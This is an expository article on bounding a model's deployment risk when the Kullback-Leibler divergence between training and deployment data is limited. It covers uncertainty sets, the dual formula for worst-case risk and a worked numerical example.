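# Learning under a bounded Kullback-Leibler divergence between training and deployment data: worst-case risk, high-probability guarantees and their conservatism

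## Training data, deployment data and the Kullback-Leibler divergence

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build and test a machine-learning model and the data it later encounters in use. After a hospital buys scanners from another maker, or an insurer starts selling in a new country, an error rate measured the year before may no longer apply. One mathematical approach is to assume that the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two data distributions stays below some limit, then work out how badly the model could perform within that limit. The KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

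### Loss, risk and the shared distribution

The user of a model chooses a loss function, which assigns each prediction a number according to how much harm it does. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. The loss is 3,000,000 if the alarm stays silent during a fire, 2,000 if a false alarm brings out the fire brigade, and zero if the output is correct. The risk of a model is its average loss over the distribution that produces the cases. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer, or the failure rate.

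P is the training distribution, which generates the training, validation and test data, and Q is the deployment distribution, which generates the data the model receives in use. The risk under P cannot be observed directly, but the average loss on a test sample estimates it. If the sample was not used to choose the model, this estimate is unbiased and becomes more precise as the sample grows. A million test cases from P give a very precise estimate of the risk under P, but they do not determine the risk under Q unless Q and P are the same. If they differ, Seldin writes, test results "clearly do not represent the quantity we are interested in".

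One example is a neural network for detecting broken necks, from a competition of the Radiological Society of North America. It is one of six diagnostic models that Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, all tested both on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere. The network raised a false alarm for 6% of patients without a fracture in the competition data and for 30% in a group of older trauma patients, while the share of real fractures it caught was almost the same (85% and 86%). The 30% is imprecise because it comes from 50 patients without a fracture (95% confidence interval about 19% to 44%), and the reviewers saw a high risk of bias in how the study had selected its patients. The fall in specificity was also the largest among the six models. Some loss of accuracy is common, though.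 An earlier review that Suleman and colleagues cite found it in 81% of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology.

The choice of loss matters in this example too. *SpineMAE*, a paper on a rival detector, lists a second result for the same network on outside data. The network missed 14% of fractures when the task was to flag the patient, and about 42% when it had to identify the broken vertebra. A model can therefore have a different risk for each loss on the same distribution, and a guarantee covers only one of those risks.

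Developers can test a model on later data or on data from another hospital. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, argues that routine care seldom preserves the conditions of these or any other usual form of validation, because workflows and record-keeping keep changing. Sometimes the model itself causes the change. Seldin mentions forecasts of congestion on a network link, which no longer hold once operators use them to reroute traffic.

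### Shifts in the input and shifts in the outcome

Each case consists of an input X, such as a scan, and an outcome Y, such as whether the neck is broken. Their joint distribution is made up of the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X, and either can change. In a covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X stays the same. For example, more elderly patients may arrive, but a given scan is as likely to indicate a fracture as before. In a conditional shift, often called concept shift, the distribution of Y given X changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a revised treatment protocol, after which patients with the same features have different outcomes. Both shifts can occur together.

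The distinction matters in practice because covariate shift alone is fairly easy to correct. Analysts collect inputs from deployment, which need no labels, and give more weight to training cases whose inputs are more common in deployment than in training. Unlabelled inputs provide no information about a conditional shift.

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested whether covariate shift explains the differences between sites in two large replication projects in the social sciences, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. It used the data from one site to compute a prediction interval for the result at another, and counted how often the interval contained the actual result. Intervals that assumed no shift failed too often, and so did intervals that corrected for differences in age, gender, education and similar variables, even though the laboratories had tried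 to follow the same procedure. On the paper's standardized scale, the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift, but it was not negligible. The paper restricts this finding to settings like replication studies, where people try to keep conditions constant. In most deployments people make much less effort to do so, so a limit on the shift should cover inputs and outcomes jointly.

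### The likelihood ratio and the definition of KL

The likelihood ratio of an outcome x is Q(x)/P(x), the number of times more probable x is in deployment than in training. Suppose a model fails on 10% of cases under P and 20% under Q. The likelihood ratio of a failure is 2, and that of a success is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The ratio turns averages under P into averages under Q. As long as P gives positive probability to everything that can happen under Q,

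average loss under Q = average under P of (likelihood ratio × loss).

Deployment risk is therefore training risk with the cases reweighted, and a limit on the shift is a limit on the weights.

The KL divergence summarizes the likelihood ratio in one number. It is the average, under Q, of the ratio's logarithm:

KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum and densities replace the probabilities. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. In the example,

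KL(Q||P) = 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.139 − 0.094 ≈ 0.044 nats.

Single terms can be negative, as the second one is here, but the sum never is. The proof uses the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t. Setting t = P(x)/Q(x) and averaging under Q turns the left side into −KL(Q||P) and the right side into the total probability that P gives to the outcomes possible under Q, minus 1. The right side is at most zero, so KL(Q||P) is at least zero. It equals zero only when Q and P are identical.

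The order of the two distributions matters because the log ratio of their probabilities is averaged under the first one. Exchanging them in the example gives KL(P||Q) = 0.1 × ln(1/2) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8), about 0.037 nats instead of 0.044. The difference can be much larger. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that always lands heads, KL(Q||P) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while KL(P||Q) is infinite, since tails has probability one half under P and zero under Q.

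KL(Q||P) is also infinite whenever something that has probability zero under P can occur under Q. For example, if the data record the scanner type, the divergence is infinite even if only one deployment scan in a million comes from a type that could never have appeared in the training data. Cases that occur under P but have probability zero under Q do not make the divergence infinite.

### How large a nat is

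For a continuous example, take a measurement that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in training and mean d in deployment, with variance 1 in both. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is dx − d²/2. The average of x under Q is d, so the divergence is d² − d²/2 = d²/2, which quadruples when d doubles.

| Change from P to Q | KL in nats |
|---|---|
| Failure rate from 1% to 2% | 0.004 |
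| Failure rate from 10% to 20% | 0.044 |
| Failure rate from 10% to 50% | 0.51 |
| Normal mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.005 |
| Normal mean moves by 0.3 standard deviations | 0.045 |
| Normal mean moves by 1 standard deviation | 0.5 |
| Normal mean moves by 2 standard deviations | 2 |

The failure rate doubles in both of the first two rows, but the doubling from 1% requires less than a tenth of the divergence that the other does. A KL limit that allows only a small relative increase in common failures can therefore allow a large relative increase in rare ones.

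Nats can also be read as a measure of evidence. Seldin shows that if the true failure rate is p, the probability that a sample of n independent cases has a failure rate of exactly q is at most exp(−n × KL), where KL is the divergence of q from p. If the true rate is 10% and the sample rate is 20%, the divergence is 0.044 nats. The bound on the probability of 20 failures in 100 cases is then exp(−4.4), or about 1.2%. This bound is loose, since the exact probability is about 0.12%. For 200 failures in 1,000 cases, the bound is about 5 in 10²⁰. A divergence of this size is therefore hard to detect in a few dozen cases but clear in a thousand.

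### The chain rule and the data-processing inequality

The probability of a pair (X, Y) is the probability of X times the probability of Y given X. The likelihood ratio of the pair is a product in the same way, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging under Q gives the chain rule:

KL of the pair = KL(Q(X)||P(X)) + average over X from Q of KL(Q(Y|X)||P(Y|X)).

The first term is the covariate shift and the second the conditional shift, so a single limit on the joint divergence covers both. Suppose the share of elderly patients rises from 10% to 20% and the fracture rate among the elderly also rises from 10% to 20%, while nothing changes among the young. The first change adds 0.044 nats. The second has the same divergence within the elderly group, but that group makes up only 20% of deployment patients, so it adds 0.009 nats. The total is 0.053 nats.

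The split is limited by inputs that never occur under P, because they have no training distribution of outcomes to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of conditional shift is then ill-defined. In the KL version, the first term is already infinite in that case.

The same argument applies to a sequence of any length, such as the successive actions of a robot, so the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences of the steps. The divergence at each step compares Q and P given everything that came before, and the expectation is over the histories that arise under Q. When the steps are independent, the total is the sum of their separate divergences. One hundred independent cases with a divergence of 0.044 nats each have a total divergence of 4.4 nats, and a thousand independent measurements whose means each move by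 a tenth of a standard deviation have a total of 5 nats. A stated limit on KL therefore means little unless we know whether it applies to one case or to a whole run of them.

The data-processing inequality applies when training and deployment data pass through the same procedure, which may be deterministic, such as a classifier, or random. It states that the KL divergence between the two output distributions is at most the divergence between the two input distributions. The proof applies the chain rule to the pair (X, Z), where X is the input and Z is the output, in both orders. Starting with X, the divergence of the pair equals that of X, because the distribution of Z given X is the same in training and deployment. Starting with Z, it equals the divergence of Z plus a term that cannot be negative. The divergence of Z is therefore at most that of X.

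The normal measurement whose mean moves by one standard deviation, a divergence of 0.5 nats, provides a numerical check. If an alarm threshold is set so that 10% of training cases exceed it, 39% of deployment cases will exceed it. The divergence between alarm rates of 39% and 10% is 0.29 nats. The other 0.21 nats is lost because the alarm records only whether each measurement exceeds the threshold.

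By the inequality, if KL(Q||P) is at most 0.1 nats for whole cases, it is also at most 0.1 nats for the event "the model fails", so the problem involves only two probabilities instead of millions of pixels. The inequality also means that a change in an observed rate sets a minimum for the shift that produced it. The neck-fracture detector's false alarm rate rose from 6% to 30%, a divergence of 0.28 nats, so the scans of patients without a fracture must have diverged by at least that much. If the new rate was 19%, the lower end of the confidence interval, the minimum is about 0.1 nats. This calculation can't give a maximum, because the scans may also have differed in ways that didn't affect the alarm.

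A simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, holds for every event A: |Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ √(KL(Q||P)/2).

For a divergence of 0.044 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of any event to change by up to 15 percentage points, whereas the failure rate in the example changed by 10.

In actual deployments, unlike in these examples, nobody knows Q beforehand. An analyst may have a sample from P and a reason to believe that KL(Q||P) is at most some number ρ, called the radius. The many distributions that satisfy this bound form a KL ball. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field that judges decisions by how they perform under the worst distribution in a set of possible distributions, and traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. For a model about to be deployed, the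 question is what a bound on the KL divergence can guarantee about the model's loss and failure rate in deployment.

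## Which shifts a KL bound admits and which it excludes

The KL ball around P, the set of all Q with KL(Q||P) ≤ ρ, contains only P at ρ = 0 and grows as ρ grows. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, rewrite the set in terms of the likelihood ratio L = Q/P. A function L on the possible cases describes a member of the ball if

- L is never negative,
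- the average of L under P is 1, and
- the average of L ln L under P is at most ρ.

The first two conditions make Q a probability distribution. The third is the KL bound, since averaging ln L under Q is the same as averaging L ln L under P. Every member of the ball therefore only reweights cases that P can already produce. Because L ln L is convex in L, a mixture of two members is also a member. Finding the worst Q is thus a convex optimization problem, in which any local optimum is global.

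### From worst-case decisions to KL balls

Worst-case decision rules are older than KL balls. Abraham Wald's maximin rule, from the early years of decision theory, ranks decisions by their worst outcome. A later version ranks them by their worst expected outcome over a set of probability distributions. Kuhn and colleagues trace this version to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, in which many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized such preferences in 1989, but their axioms don't specify which distributions belong in the set.

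*Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000) limits the relative entropy, another name for KL divergence, between the noise that actually disturbs a control system and the noise in the engineer's model. Earlier methods limited the total energy of the disturbance, which suits a fixed signal better than random noise. According to *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006), the main attraction of relative entropy was that it made the problem solvable. It turns the worst-case problem into one with an exponential penalty on cost, which engineers already had methods to solve.

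Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, connected this work to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. Their decision maker has one approximating model, doubts it, and plans against an imaginary opponent who picks the worst alternative within a relative-entropy limit. The KL ball around the model serves as the set of priors, which Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not specify.

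In 2013, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues in operations research studied sets based on f-divergences for problems with finitely many possible outcomes. An f-divergence is the average under P of a convex function of the likelihood ratio L, and KL uses the function L ln L. Hu and Hong's version also covers continuous and unbounded quantities.

### A change in the mix of groups

Suppose 70% of training scans come from clinic A, 20% from clinic B and 10% from clinic C. In deployment the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%, while the patients within each clinic are the same as before. The likelihood ratio depends only on the clinic: it is 0.71 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. If the data record the clinic, then

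KL(Q||P) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.2 × ln 1 + 0.3 × ln 3 ≈ 0.16 nats.

This shift lies inside a ball of radius 0.2 but outside one of radius 0.1. At radius 0.1, clinic C could grow from 10% to about 26% if the other two shrank in proportion.

The KL divergence is finite even if all deployment cases come from one group in the training data. If every deployment scan came from clinic C, the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. For a group that made up one training case in 10,000, it would be 9.2 nats. If the data do not record the clinic, the divergence is the same or smaller, by the data-processing inequality.

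The ball also contains many shifts other than changes in the mix. With the same 0.16 nats, an adversary could give more weight to the patients within a single clinic whom the model misdiagnoses. Someone who is sure that only the mix will change is making a weaker assumption than necessary by using a KL ball.

### A kind of input that was impossible in training

The KL divergence is infinite if deployment includes inputs that P cannot produce, such as scans from the new scanner type, but it can be tiny if P gives them even a very small probability. Suppose one deployment scan in a million comes from the new scanner, and P gives it a probability of one in a billion instead of zero. The divergence is then about 0.000006 nats. For it to reach 0.1 nats, the scanner's probability under P would have to be about e^100,000 times smaller than its share in deployment.

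The result therefore depends on whether the new scanner had zero probability in training or only an extremely small one, and no test sample of realistic size can distinguish the two. Developers sometimes know the answer from how they selected the data. For example, if they removed all patients under 18, children have probability zero under P.

If a shift has infinite KL, no KL ball of finite radius contains it, so no guarantee for such a ball applies. The shift need not cause a large loss, however. If it affects only one scan in a million, it can raise the failure rate by at most one in a million.

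The restriction becomes much tighter if an analyst centres the ball on a finite sample instead of on P. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that only values in the sample can then have positive probability. If the measurement is continuous, a new case will almost certainly differ from every value in the sample. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) concludes that the ball then contains the true distribution with probability zero. This holds at any radius, even when nothing has shifted. A guarantee for continuous data therefore needs a ball around P, plus a separate allowance for sampling error.

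### A small movement of every input

If a thermometer reports whole degrees in training and its replacement reads 0.1 degrees higher, none of the new readings could have occurred under P. KL(Q||P) is therefore infinite, although most users would call the change trivial.

The same can happen to continuous data that occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the example of points spread evenly along a vertical line segment in a plane. Moving the segment sideways by any distance, however small, makes KL infinite in both directions. This matters for images because researchers often model them as lying on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that adding random noise of any size to data on such a surface also makes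 KL infinite.

If the training data contain noise in every measurement, KL is finite but can be large. When each measurement moves by d and has independent normal noise of standard deviation s, the earlier formula gives d²/(2s²) nats per measurement. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If they range from 0 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, brightening each by 0.01 adds 0.005 nats per value, or about 61 nats in total. This figure is for repeated pictures of a single scene. If brightness already varies among the training images, the divergence can be far smaller, because many brightened images will resemble other training images.

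Hansen and colleagues describe a related restriction for processes that fluctuate continuously in time, where a finite relative entropy allows the drift to change but not the volatility. Dividing one unit of time into n slices shows why. Each slice adds an independent normal step with variance 1/n.

- A drift of 1 moves the mean of each step by 1/n, which is 1/√n standard deviations. This contributes 1/(2n) nats per slice, so the total is 0.5 nats for any n.
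- A 10% rise in volatility contributes about 0.0097 nats per slice. The total is about 1 nat for 100 slices and 97 nats for 10,000, and it has no limit as the slices get finer.

One remedy is to describe the data more coarsely. Rounding the thermometer readings to whole degrees removes the 0.1 and brings KL back to zero. An analyst can also put the bound on the features that a model extracts from its input, or on the model's losses. By the data-processing inequality, KL is never larger for these than for the raw inputs. The bound then holds only for that model, and retraining the model requires a new bound.

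### Exchanging the two distributions

The set of all Q with KL(P||Q) ≤ ρ does allow outcomes that are impossible under P. How much probability they can have follows from the data-processing inequality. Let m be the total probability that Q gives to them. The event "the outcome is possible under P" has probability 1 under P and 1 − m under Q, so

KL(P||Q) ≥ 1 × ln(1/(1 − m)) = −ln(1 − m).

Let m be the probability that the deployment distribution Q places outside the support of the training distribution P. If KL(P||Q) is at most ρ, then −ln(1 − m) ≤ ρ, so m ≤ 1 − exp(−ρ). Q reaches this limit when it multiplies all of P's probabilities by 1 − m and places the remaining m anywhere outside P's support. The limit is 1% at ρ = 0.01, 9.5% at ρ = 0.1 and 63% at ρ = 1.

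The reversed set excludes any Q that gives zero probability to something possible under P. If clinic C closes, KL(P||Q) is infinite, while KL(Q||P) is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. By the same calculation, outcomes with a combined probability of up to 1 − exp(−ρ) under P can disappear within a KL ball of radius ρ.

Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, say an outcome "pops" when it newly appears and is "suppressed" when it disappears. They tested both effects on a plan for two electricity generators with uncertain demand and availability, using six scenarios. In one run, five scenarios had one observation each and the most expensive had none. A KL ball of any radius would have kept the unobserved scenario's probability at zero, but with the reversed KL and a radius of 1.107, the worst-case distribution gave it a probability of 63%, close to the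 formula's limit of 67%.

KL(Q||P) suits a deployment that selects from a broad training distribution or reweights it, such as a product trained on data from forty countries and sold in one. KL(P||Q) is better if all the old kinds of case will continue and an unknown share of new ones may appear, but bounding it gives much weaker guarantees. A model that never fails under P also never fails under any Q with bounded KL(Q||P). If the bound is instead KL(P||Q) ≤ 0.1, the model's failure rate can be as high as 9.5% if it fails on the new cases.

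Love and Bayraksan also relate the choice to the quality of the data. They advise against suppression if the scenarios come from good observations, and recommend popping when experts have named plausible scenarios that nobody has observed. The reversed KL is also linked to sampling error through the likelihood of the observed data. The order of the arguments is worth checking in every paper. For example, Love and Bayraksan list Hu and Hong among the users of the reversed KL, but Hu and Hong define their set with KL(Q||P).

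### Other uncertainty sets

The total variation distance between Q and P is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. A ball of radius r around P lets an adversary move up to probability r from any outcomes to any others, including outcomes that have zero probability under P. This suits situations where up to a fraction r of cases may be replaced by something unknown. A failure rate of 1% can then rise to 1% plus r, so with r = 5%, even a nearly perfect model cannot be guaranteed a failure rate below 5%.

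The chi-square divergence is the variance of the likelihood ratio under P, the average of (L − 1)². Like KL, it is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under P. It increases faster than KL as the likelihood ratio grows, so it suits moderate changes across many cases better than a large increase in the probability of a few rare ones. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the chi-square divergence is at most r, the average of any quantity changes by at most √r times its standard deviation under P.

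KL and chi-square both belong to the Cressie-Read family, which has one adjustable number β. A member of the family is the average under P of

(L^β − βL + β − 1) / (β(β − 1)).

At β = 2 this is half the chi-square divergence. As β approaches 1 it becomes KL(Q||P), and as β approaches 0 it becomes KL(P||Q). A higher β penalizes large likelihood ratios more heavily. Outcomes that are possible under Q but not under P add a finite amount to the divergence when β is below 1 and make it infinite when β is 1 or more.

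The Wasserstein distance is the only one here that uses the distance between inputs. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. It suits small movements, such as sensor drift and recalibration. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example of the line segment, it equals the distance the segment moved. A Wasserstein ball of any positive radius can also include any new outcome, as long as little enough probability moves there. At radius 0.1, for example, up to 1% of the probability can move a distance of 10.

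In a contamination set, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, every member has the form

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where R can be any distribution. It describes a deployment in which most cases are the same as before and a share ε comes from an unknown source, such as broken sensors or spam. The worst-case risk is (1 − ε) times the average loss under P, plus ε times the largest possible loss, as Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, show. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case risk is infinite for every positive ε. Their solution is to estimate from data a region that holds most of the probability, allow contamination only inside it, and bound the contribution of the rest separately.

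Credal sets come from the theory of imprecise probability. A credal set is a closed, convex set of plausible distributions, and the "upper expectation" of the loss over this set is the worst-case risk.

Contamination can also run in reverse, with P = (1 − ε)Q + εR, where Q results from deleting up to a share ε of the training cases. Adding cases keeps P/Q at or below 1/(1 − ε), so KL(P||Q) is at most −ln(1 − ε). Deleting cases puts the same limit on Q/P, so KL(Q||P) is at most −ln(1 − ε). With ε = 9.5%, both KL bounds are 0.1 nats.

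The narrowest choice fixes a list of groups and lets only their shares change. If any mix is possible, the worst-case risk is the highest risk in any group. An analyst who can limit how much the shares change may put a divergence bound on the shares alone. Kuhn and colleagues mention a chi-square set of this kind for customer demand. These sets exclude any change within a group.

The table gives the value of each measure for three shifts. Each clinic counts as a single point, and the contaminated share is the smallest ε that could produce the shift.

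| Measure | Clinic shares go from 70/20/10 to 50/20/30 | 1% of cases are of a new kind | Whole-degree readings all rise by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q from P) | 0.16 | infinite | infinite |
| Reversed KL | 0.13 | 0.01 | infinite |
| Chi-square | 0.46 | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Contaminated share | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 0.2 × distance from A to C | 0.01 × distance to the new kind | 0.1 degrees |

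### The case for KL and the case against it

Of KL's advantages, Hu and Hong stress tractability most. They show that problems with a KL ball are often no harder to solve than the same problems with a single known distribution. KL also adds up over a sequence of cases or steps, by the chain rule, which makes it convenient for systems that act repeatedly. Chi-square does not add up this way. For independent steps, one plus the total divergence is the product of one plus each step's divergence.

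KL is also invariant to any reversible change in how the data are written, because the change leaves every likelihood ratio the same. KL is therefore equal whether temperatures are recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A Wasserstein distance is 1.8 times as large in Fahrenheit as in Celsius, and if the data include both temperature and blood pressure, someone has to decide how many degrees equal one unit of pressure. A good measure of distance is much harder to find for photographs or text.

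The main objection to KL follows from the same invariance. Relabelling can make neighbours of inputs that were far apart without changing KL, so KL cannot depend on how similar two inputs are. *Primal-Dual Wasserstein GAN* (2018) makes this criticism of all f-divergences, which compare only the probabilities of identical outcomes. If a model's training data cover only adults up to age 60, KL is infinite whether the new patients are 61 years old or newborn, although the model is much more likely to work for the 61-year-olds. No measure can both take similarity into account and stay the same under every relabelling, so the choice of measure depends on whether the analyst has a trustworthy distance between inputs.

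A small KL is also a stronger assumption than a small value of the other distances. If KL(Q||P) is at most 0.1, Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to about 0.22. If, in addition, no two inputs are more than a distance D apart, the Wasserstein distance is at most about 0.22 × D. Arjovsky and colleagues prove the general ordering, and their line segment example shows that a small Wasserstein distance doesn't imply a small KL.

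Analysts who expect both reweighting and a few unfamiliar inputs can combine two of the sets. Suppose a share 1 − ε of deployment cases follows some distribution in the KL ball and the other ε is arbitrary. The risk is then at most (1 − ε) times the worst-case risk in the ball, plus ε times the largest possible loss. For the fire alarm in the house worth 3,000,000 kroner, unfamiliar conditions in 0.1% of cases add at most 3,000 kroner to the average loss per case. The value of ε is an assumption separate from the KL bound.

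## The worst-case average loss inside a KL ball

The worst-case risk is the largest average loss that any deployment distribution Q in the KL ball can produce. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the search through them reduces to the choice of one positive number α:

worst-case risk = minimum over α > 0 of { α ln E_P[exp(loss/α)] + αρ }.

E_P stands for the average under P, so the right side involves only the training distribution and the radius ρ.

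### Deriving the formula

The deployment risk is E_P[L × loss], where L is the likelihood ratio Q/P. The worst-case risk is the largest value this can take when L is non-negative, averages 1 under P and keeps the KL divergence at or below ρ.

The derivation starts by replacing the limit on KL with a price. Let each nat cost α units of loss, and maximize

E_Q[loss] − α (KL(Q||P) − ρ)

over all Q, inside the ball or outside it. For a Q inside the ball, the bracket is zero or negative, so this expression is at least as large as the average loss. Its maximum over all Q is therefore at least the worst-case risk, whatever the value of α.

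Now hold α fixed and look for the best Q. Giving slightly more weight to a case x gains loss(x) and costs α(ln L(x) + 1). Since the weights must average 1, extra weight on one case has to come from another. At the maximum no such exchange helps, so loss(x) − α ln L(x) must be the same for every x. This gives

L(x) = exp(loss(x)/α) / Z, with Z = E_P[exp(loss/α)].

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. A case's weight grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) for every additional α units of loss, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. We write Q_α for the tilted distribution.

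A short calculation confirms that Q_α is the best choice. For any Q, the log-likelihood ratio splits into two parts:

ln(Q/P) = ln(Q/Q_α) + loss/α − ln Z.

Averaging under Q, multiplying by α and rearranging gives

E_Q[loss] − α KL(Q||P) = α ln Z − α KL(Q||Q_α).

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only if Q = Q_α, so the maximum of the left side is α ln Z. Adding back αρ shows that

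worst-case risk ≤ α ln E_P[exp(loss/α)] + αρ for every α > 0.

The inequality becomes an equality when α is chosen so that KL(Q_α||P) = ρ, because Q_α then lies in the ball and its average loss equals the right side. If the loss is bounded and not constant, KL(Q_α||P) rises continuously from zero as α falls, up to a limit of ln(1/m), where m is the probability of the largest possible loss under P. Such an α therefore exists for every radius below ln(1/m). At larger radii, the ball includes a Q under which every case has the largest loss. Hu and Hong show that the formula then reaches that loss in the limit as α goes to zero.

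Kuhn and colleagues prove that the equality also holds for unbounded losses, at every positive radius, as long as the average loss under P is not minus infinity. In some of these cases no Q in the ball attains the worst-case risk, although the average loss under Q can come arbitrarily close to it.

### What the terms mean

The multiplier α has the units of the loss. Its optimal value is the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with the radius ρ, so increasing ρ by a small amount ε adds about αε to that risk.

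α ln E_P[exp(loss/α)] is the entropic risk. It approaches the ordinary average loss as α grows and the largest possible loss as α shrinks to zero. By the calculation above, it equals the highest value, over all distributions Q, of the average loss under Q minus α KL(Q‖P), with the divergence measured in nats.

With f written for loss/α, the same result reads

ln E_P[exp(f)] = maximum over Q of { E_Q[f] − KL(Q||P) }.

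This is one form of the Donsker-Varadhan formula. The other form expresses KL(Q||P) as the maximum of E_Q[f] − ln E_P[exp(f)] over all functions f. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) uses this other form and credits it to a 1975 paper by Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. Both forms imply the inequality from the previous derivation, that the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[exp(f)].

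Fixing ρ and fixing α lead to different measures of risk. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2023) describes the worst-case risk over a set of distributions as a coherent risk measure. Doubling every loss therefore doubles the worst-case risk at a given radius, so the same radius can be used whether losses are in kroner or euros. The entropic risk at a fixed α lacks this property, so an analyst who sets α directly must choose it again after any change of units.

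Hu and Hong also connect the formula to an older way of bounding large losses. Let t = α ln Z + αρ. By Markov's inequality, the probability under P that the loss is at least t is at most E_P[exp((loss − t)/α)] = exp(−ρ). At radius 3, the loss therefore reaches the worst-case risk in at most 5% of training cases. At radius 0.05 the bound is 95%, which is of no practical use.

### A worked example

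Suppose a model's loss is 0 in 90% of training cases, 1 in 9% and 10 in 1%, so its average loss is 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19. Let the radius be 0.05 nats, slightly more than the divergence needed to double a failure rate from 10% to 20%.

Trying a few values of α in the formula gives the following upper bounds.

| α | α ln E_P[exp(loss/α)] + 0.05α |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.652 |
| 5.694 | 0.644 |
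| 6 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.763 |
| 20 | 1.221 |

The minimum is at α ≈ 5.694. There, exp(1/α) is 1.192 and exp(10/α) is 5.790, so

Z = 0.90 + 0.09 × 1.192 + 0.01 × 5.790 = 1.0652,

and the bound is 5.694 × (ln 1.0652 + 0.05) ≈ 0.644. Every other row is also a valid upper bound, so an analyst who picks a poor α gets a looser guarantee but not a false one.

Dividing the three exponentials by Z gives the likelihood ratios of the worst distribution.

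| Loss | Probability under P | Likelihood ratio | Probability under the worst Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.94 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 1.12 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 5.44 | 0.054 |

The average loss under this Q is 0.101 + 0.544 ≈ 0.644, which matches the bound. Its divergence from P is

0.845 ln 0.94 + 0.101 ln 1.12 + 0.054 ln 5.44 ≈ −0.053 + 0.011 + 0.092 = 0.050 nats.

The worst-case risk is more than three times the training average, and about 98% of the increase comes from the rarest outcome, whose probability rises from 1% to 5.4%. An accurate result therefore depends heavily on an accurate estimate of that 1%. Raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.06 would add about 0.055 to the worst-case risk, close to the 0.057 predicted from α. At a radius of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the worst-case risk reaches 10, because the ball then contains a deployment in which every case has the largest loss.

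### The approximation for small radii

For small ρ the best α is large, and the entropic risk is then close to the mean plus variance/(2α). Shapiro and colleagues insert this into the formula and minimize mean + variance/(2α) + αρ. The best α is the standard deviation divided by √(2ρ), and the result is

worst-case risk ≈ mean + √(2ρ × variance).

The formula is exact when the loss has a normal distribution. Hu and Hong show that the worst Q is also normal, with the same variance and a mean that is √(2ρ) standard deviations higher. This agrees with the earlier result that moving a normal distribution's mean by d standard deviations produces a KL divergence of d²/2 nats.

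In the example, the variance is 1.054, so the approximation gives 0.19 + √(0.1 × 1.054) ≈ 0.51, whereas the exact value is 0.64. The approximation underestimates the increase over 0.19 by more than a quarter, which is the unsafe direction for an error. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) derives the next term of the expansion, ρκ/(3 × variance), where κ is the average of (loss − mean)³ under P. This term is positive when the loss has a long right tail, as in the example, where κ is 9.48.

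| Radius | Exact worst-case risk | Mean + √(2ρ × variance) | With Lam's extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.308 |
| 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.515 | 0.665 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.22 | 2.72 |

The error arises because tilting changes the variance of the loss. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) shows that as 1/α increases, the average loss rises at a rate equal to the variance under the tilted distribution. In the example, this variance grows from 1.05 under P to 5.12 under the worst Q, but the approximation keeps it at 1.05. Rare, large losses make the discrepancy worse.

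An analyst can still use the approximate α safely by putting it into the exact formula. Here the approximate α is 3.25, which gives a bound of 0.86. This bound is looser than 0.64 but, unlike 0.51, it is guaranteed to hold.

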